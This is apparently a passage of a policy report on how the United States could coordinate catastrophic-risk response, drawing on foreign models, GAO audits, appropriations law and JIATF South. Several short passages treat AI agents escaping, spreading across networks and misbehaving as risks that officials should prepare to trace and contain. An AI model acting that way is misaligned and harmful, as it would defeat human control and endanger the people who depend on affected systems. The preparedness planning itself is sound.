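These systems succeed partly because the officials who run them know one another. New Zealand's chief executives work in one city, often know one another, and in many cases keep their jobs through a change of government. American secretaries and their deputies usually leave with the President, so a US committee at that level would have to rebuild its working relationships every four or eight years. Singapore has had even more continuity than New Zealand, because one party has governed it since before independence.

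Even in a country as small as New Zealand, ODESC stopped working as a decision-making body once 40 agencies attended. A US committee that included every relevant agency would have the same problem from the start. A US committee would therefore need a small core of members and a rule for adding others.

Finland, New Zealand and Singapore have no states with their own governors, police and health laws. When New Zealand's ODESC picks a lead agency, that agency deals mainly with other national bodies and local councils. An American lead agency would also need the cooperation of 50 governors, some of whom are the President's political opponents.

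Their governments can also change the law quickly. New Zealand's parliament passed its main COVID-19 law in May 2020, a day after the government introduced it. But acting quickly can lead to legal mistakes. A New Zealand court later found that the first nine days of the national lockdown had been unlawful because officials had not issued the right order. Congress can also act fast, but a President cannot count on its support, so the United States has even more reason to settle emergency powers in advance.

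Conscription helps Finland and Singapore more directly. Finland can call on a large reserve of trained citizens, and it has run defense courses for business and political leaders since the 1960s. Singapore's civil defense force relies partly on young men doing national service, and the country's soldiers helped with contact tracing and the dormitories in 2020. The closest American substitute is the National Guard, which governors normally command. It can supply drivers and medics, but it does not train most citizens or executives.

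### What the United States could adopt

Several of the most useful features don't depend on a small population or conscription. For example, the U.S. President could publish a list of who prepares for each catastrophic risk and who leads the response, and have officials update it every year. New Zealand's list is only a few pages long. An American version would show that nobody is responsible for responding to an AI agent spreading across networks.

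The President could also adopt New Zealand's conditions for calling a meeting. The White House and DHS already have staff on duty around the clock, but those staff need to know which reports warrant an interagency meeting. Under a rule like New Zealand's, a small outbreak of an unfamiliar disease could lead to a working-level meeting even if no cabinet secretary had asked for one.

Career officials should do most of this work so that it survives a change of President. A Watch Group is a better model than ODESC here because an American version could include experienced civil servants who rank below the political appointees. Its permanent staff would be better protected at FEMA than at the NSC, given the NSC's staff cuts in 2025. They would have less influence at FEMA, so the group would still need a White House official who could take disputes to the President.

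Finland's fund would be much harder to copy at full size. At €375 per resident, an American equivalent would hold more than €125 billion. Congress would also have to approve the fee and might be reluctant to give up yearly control of the money. Congress could first create a narrower fund for goods that every state would need at once, such as protective equipment, and require it to publish its accounts from the start.

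The pools would be easier to adapt to the United States, where companies already discuss threats with agencies in councils for industries such as energy and finance. Finland also has a clear link between the plans and the stockpiles, and a supply agency that pays for joint exercises. Many American pools would have to be regional, since the average population of FEMA's ten regions is six times Finland's. State officials would need seats because they control much of the response on the ground.

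AI is an exception to the problem of size because the United States has only about five leading developers. A national AI pool could therefore be as close-knit as a Finnish one. Developers, the Commerce Department's testing center, CISA and FEMA could practice tracing an escaped AI agent, cutting off its computing power and warning hospitals. But a pool works best when its members want the same thing. Fuel companies and officials both want fuel to keep flowing, whereas a developer may want to release a model that officials consider unsafe. An AI pool could therefore prepare for emergencies, but officials outside it would have to decide whether models can be released.

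## Money, staff and outside review

Interagency committees need money for staff to run exercises and follow up on decisions, but an American committee can't simply charge its member agencies. For decades, Congress has included a clause in its annual spending laws that forbids agencies to fund a committee jointly unless a statute has specifically approved support from more than one of them. This restriction is one reason some interagency bodies do little more than hold meetings.

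### The rule against passing the hat

A 1945 law let agencies share the cost of an interagency group whose work interested all of them. A President could therefore create a committee and keep it going indefinitely by "passing the hat", according to GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2008). In the 1960s Congress became concerned about the number of such groups. It banned this cost sharing in several spending laws for 1969 and extended the ban to the whole government a few years later. The ban covers free services as well as cash, though officials may still attend a committee's meetings.

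The ban has affected even uncontroversial groups. President Kennedy created Federal Executive Boards in 1961 to coordinate federal offices outside Washington, and their members shared the costs. After the ban, agencies no longer had authority to pay. In 1973, GAO's field managers asked why they had to cover the boards' charges with their own money, and GAO's lawyers concluded that the agency could not pay the charges. Congress exempted the boards in 1996.

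The ban applies to groups but not to projects. In 1925, GAO let several agencies split the cost of measuring stations on the Colorado River because each of them would use the results. Agencies could also share the cost of a study of solar storms and transformers, but not the salary of a committee's secretary. They cannot share the cost of work that one agency already has to do as part of its own mission, so DHS probably could not have other departments help pay for its catastrophic risk assessment.

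An interagency body can avoid the ban if a single host agency pays for everything. GAO (1987) confirmed that this is lawful as long as the host has a substantial stake in the outcome and the work furthers its own mission. The Super Intelligence Force, which has no known budget, could be funded this way. Clayton's intelligence office could pay for a small staff if AI threats are part of its job, but it could not collect contributions from the Pentagon and the FTC unless a law allowed it.

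A committee hosted by one agency can start quickly, but it depends on that agency's budget. HHS asked Congress for $5 million in fiscal year 2020 to run the government's biodefense effort and did not get it, according to HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds*. Other departments may also treat the committee as the host's project and send junior staff.

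Congress can also approve joint financing or give a body its own budget line. It has let agencies pool money for the projects, workshops and studies of the National Science and Technology Council, the parent of the asteroid and space-weather groups. GAO describes another arrangement, in which it pays the staff of a board that recommends federal accounting standards and bills the board's other sponsors for equal shares. CFIUS has had its own fund since 2018. Filing fees supply part of the money, and the Treasury Secretary can transfer money from the fund to other CFIUS members.

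A committee's secretariat has a tiny budget compared with what member agencies spend on their own programs, so the committee needs some influence over those larger budgets if it is to change what agencies do. In a joint review, the agencies keep their money, but one office checks whether their spending makes sense together. The White House Office of National Drug Control Policy reviews agencies' drug-control budgets, and its director can refuse to certify one as adequate, as Barry McCaffrey did with the Pentagon's in 1997. A refusal doesn't move any money by itself, but it gives Congress a reason to ask questions.

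*Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* (Friedrichs, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends a White House Office of Biopreparedness inside the NSC with "budget integration authority". The office would send Congress a single plan for biodefense spending and review the country's drugs and vaccines every year. This would address a real gap, but an NSC directorate would be as easy to dissolve as the one Bolton merged in 2018. Congress could instead give the existing pandemic office the same budget authority by statute.

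### Who controls an official's career

Most interagency bodies borrow their staff from other agencies. An official on loan from HHS knows which HHS office has the data and whom to call, which a permanent employee of the committee may not. But HHS usually still decides whether that official is promoted, so the official takes a risk by telling the committee that the department's stockpile is inadequate.

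The military had a similar problem before 1986. Officers who served on joint staffs with people from other services often fell behind in their own service. Congress then required most officers to complete a joint assignment before promotion to general or admiral, and ambitious officers began to seek those posts. Civilian departments could do the same for senior emergency planners, though many have fewer people to spare.

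A smaller step is to write a joint task into officials' performance standards. When DHS was handing over a new laboratory for dangerous animal diseases to the Agriculture Department, Agriculture included the successful transfer in the standards for the leaders and staff involved, according to GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023). GAO found in 2020 that the transfer was on track.

Borrowed staff also leave, so a committee needs a few permanent people who remember why it made its decisions and can check whether anyone carried them out. The permanent staff should not do all the work, because they would gradually lose touch with the departments. It would be sensible to have a permanent head and a small office, with detailees who know their departments well. The head should have a formal say in the detailees' evaluations, or the detailees will have little reason to put the committee's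 work first.

### Eight practices and how GAO found them

GAO has looked for patterns in interagency work since 2005. In 2012 it analyzed more than 300 of its own reports and interviewed experts, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Key Features of Cross-Agency Collaborative Mechanisms*. Two years later it studied four collaborations that it chose because they had worked, as Government Executive (2014) reported. The four collaborations dealt with homelessness, former prisoners, rental housing and the education of military children.

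For the current list of eight practices, auditors read recent research and interviewed nine specialists. They also interviewed six senior officials who had won a presidential award and had led interagency work, and analyzed 58 of 224 earlier GAO reports for examples of good and bad results.

Agencies often fail to follow even the advice that sounds obvious. For example, several agencies support replacing the radioactive materials in hospitals and factories that a terrorist could use in a dirty bomb. GAO found in 2021 that they had no shared goals and no measures of progress, and so risked working against each other.

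The evidence for GAO's eight practices is weaker than the number of reports suggests. Award winners can describe what they did, but people whose committees failed may have done the same things. GAO also selected reports partly because they had applied its earlier practices, which made the review likely to confirm those practices. It did not test whether groups that follow the practices succeed more often than groups that don't. The list gives auditors good questions, but a committee could follow all eight practices and still respond badly to a pandemic.

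### The biodefense committee

GAO had already asked many of these questions about the National Biodefense Strategy, which the first Trump administration issued in September 2018. The strategy covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The HHS Secretary chaired a steering committee of eight agencies. A Biodefense Coordination Team, with members from more than a dozen departments and agencies, supported the committee. Agencies had to report their biodefense activities so that officials could find gaps.

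GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) found that officials were unsure how the committee would decide to shift resources to fill a gap, especially if that meant moving them from one agency to another. For example, if the team had discovered that two departments were buying similar disease sensors while nobody was testing a badly needed vaccine, somebody would have had to take money from the sensors. HHS officials pointed to existing procedures, but GAO found that none of them specified who would make such a decision or enforce it.

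The current list of practices came out three years after that audit, but it fits the findings well:

| Practice | The biodefense committee in early 2020 |
|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | The strategy set shared goals for all biological threats |
| Ensure accountability | Nobody had clear responsibility for enforcing joint decisions |
| Bridge organizational cultures | No plan for getting agencies used to joint work |
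| Identify and sustain leadership | HHS led, but the White House replaced it in 2022 |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | No clear process for joint decisions |
| Include relevant participants | Eight agencies took part, but the method did not account for state and private resources |
| Leverage resources and information | No plan for staffing the effort |
| Develop written guidance | A presidential memorandum existed, but no written method for analyzing the data |

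GAO made four recommendations, and HHS agreed with all of them but fully carried out only one. In August 2020 the coordination team finished a written process for setting priorities. Members would propose priorities, discuss them and rank them by a weighted vote, and the secretaries on the steering committee would review the result. GAO accepted this because the documents "should provide more clarity". GAO was judging the procedure, so its acceptance does not show that any agency changed its budget as a result.

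The other three recommendations concerned a plan for changing agencies' habits, a written method for analyzing data, and a plan for staff and money. HHS requested money for its own work but did not set out what the other members needed, although many had said in 2019 and 2020 that they were short of staff. In October 2022 President Biden issued a new strategy and put the national security adviser in charge. According to HSToday, he also required departments to prioritize biodefense in their budgets and to practice their response. The coordination team no longer existed, and HHS said it no longer had the authority to act, so GAO closed the three recommendations as "no longer valid".

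The change may well have been an improvement, since a national security adviser has more influence over the Pentagon than the HHS Secretary has. But GAO removed three known weaknesses from its list of open problems, although no one had shown that the new structure had fixed them. In a 2021 audit, GAO studied 19 reports on exercises and real incidents from the previous decade or so. It made four recommendations to each of the departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Health and Agriculture, including that they use the steering committee to communicate about exercises. Within about a year, the White House reorganization had replaced the system that the recommendations relied on.

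### Why merging agencies won't solve it

Freeman and Rossi (2012), two law professors, argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that merging agencies or removing some of their functions will not solve problems like the biodefense committee's. Lawmakers often have reasons for dividing authority, and they keep doing it. The average law gives powers to almost three agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Merging agencies that handle catastrophic risks would only move the boundaries between agencies. A single department of biodefense, for example, would still need the FBI's investigators and the Agriculture Department's veterinarians, and absorbing them would cut them off from the rest of their work.

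Freeman and Rossi recommend choosing among several tools instead. Congress can require agencies to interact, through a rule as weak as having to ask for another agency's opinion or as strong as needing its consent to act. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is near the weak end because it doesn't require anyone to agree to anything. Agencies can also sign formal agreements about who does what, or make policy jointly, as the EPA and the highway safety agency did in 2010 when they issued matching rules on cars' emissions and fuel economy.

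Requiring every agency's consent makes sense before a catastrophe, when there is time to argue about a stockpile or a safety standard. During a fast outbreak it could be disastrous, because any agency could delay the response. A signed agreement is easier and quicker to change than a law, but a new secretary may ignore it.

Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that writing coordination into statute may blur who is accountable to the President and give ordinary executive agencies some of the independence of regulatory commissions. Shah's preferred remedy is to involve the President in the coordination from the beginning. CFIUS largely meets this concern because the President makes the decision when its members disagree.

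Most joint policymaking is voluntary, according to the same research on interagency work. Agencies presumably cooperate most readily when each gains something soon. Preparing for a disaster that may be fifty years away offers little immediate benefit, so lessons from voluntary cooperation may not apply.

### A task force against cocaine smuggling

Joint Interagency Task Force South, based in Key West, Florida, is probably the most admired interagency body in the US government. It combines intelligence on drug smuggling at sea and in the air, directs ships and aircraft to find the smugglers, and passes the cases to officers who can make arrests. It began in 1989 as a military task force and took its present name in 2003. One director said in Diálogo Américas' *JIATF South* that it worked with 16 US agencies and 20 countries.

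The task force accounted for more than 80 percent of the cocaine that federal, state and local authorities stopped, according to Small Wars Journal's *Joint Interagency Task Force--South* (2011). That is an unusually clear result for an interagency body, but it doesn't show how much cocaine got through. The task force watches the main sea routes from South America, where the largest shipments travel, so any competent organization in its place would probably account for a large share.

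*Joint Interagency Task Force–South* (Munsing and Lamb, 2011) examines why the task force succeeded, because others had copied it after only superficial study. It assesses the task force on ten factors drawn from research on teams whose members have different specialties. The task force keeps a low profile and lets other agencies take the credit, which gives them a reason to bring it their best information. The director quoted by Diálogo Américas pointed to trust and long relationships.

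The task force has other advantages. Its staff work in one place toward a result they can count. Its director is normally a Coast Guard admiral, which helps because the Coast Guard is both a military service and a law enforcement agency. The staff also get constant practice because smuggling is so frequent. If a handover from a Navy ship to a Coast Guard team goes wrong, they can correct the problem before the next boat leaves Colombia.

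A committee on supervolcanoes could copy the shared office, but supereruptions are too rare to give its staff regular practice. AI incidents are a closer match because AI agents already misbehave often enough for officials to learn from each case.

Even this well-known case does not show which factor mattered most, because Munsing and Lamb examined one successful organization and did not compare it with similar ones that failed. NDU Press (2015) also praises an American program that trained and armed the Bosnian Federation's forces after the war there, but this example has the same problem. The explanation for the program's success comes from Lamb, who had been its deputy head.

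### What can be measured

Auditors can measure several things that ought to change if a catastrophic risk body is doing its job. Counting catastrophes is not a reliable test, because twenty years without a severe pandemic may be due to the body's work or to luck. Its members' own opinion of it is also a weak guide, because people tend to think well of meetings they helped to run.

Exercises are the most useful of these, provided that auditors check what happened afterwards. A committee may learn nothing from its exercises unless it returns to the gaps they reveal, as NASA does with its asteroid exercises. An outside team should choose the scenario and keep some of it secret until the day. It could record how long officials took to reach the right people, whether they knew who was in charge, and how many gaps from earlier exercises remained.

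The share of recommendations that agencies carry out is easy to calculate but can be misleading. GAO publishes the status of each of its recommendations, and its testimony *Biodefense* (2022) drew on 29 earlier ones. A fair score would give more weight to a missing vaccine supply than to a missing memo, and it would separate the problems that agencies fixed from those that dropped out because of a reorganization, as three did in the biodefense audit.

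Auditors could check whether a committee's priorities affect spending by comparing them each year with what agencies requested and what Congress provided. If a committee ranks a need first and no agency requests more money for it in the next two years, the ranking probably had no effect. The comparison would also show whether a need went without new money because agencies didn't request it or because Congress didn't provide it. The public version would have gaps because some nuclear and intelligence programs are secret.

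Congress could make these checks routine. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2025), GAO has asked Congress to require interagency groups to write collaboration plans based on the eight practices, at least for problems on GAO's list of high-risk areas. The requirement might produce more paperwork than cooperation unless someone checks the plans against results. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) suggests that lawmakers ask officials what they learned from leading the responses to COVID-19 and mpox and how they have acted on it. Annual hearings on this would make it harder to leave the same problem unaddressed indefinitely.

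The government could also produce better evidence by introducing changes in some regions first. Congress could pay for a small permanent preparedness staff in five of FEMA's ten regions, chosen at random, and leave the other five unchanged for three years. Outside evaluators could then run the same exercises in all ten and count the gaps each region closed. Ten regions are too few to detect a small difference, and performance in an exercise may not match performance in a catastrophe. Still, a large difference would be better evidence for permanent staff than another study of a committee that is already well regarded.
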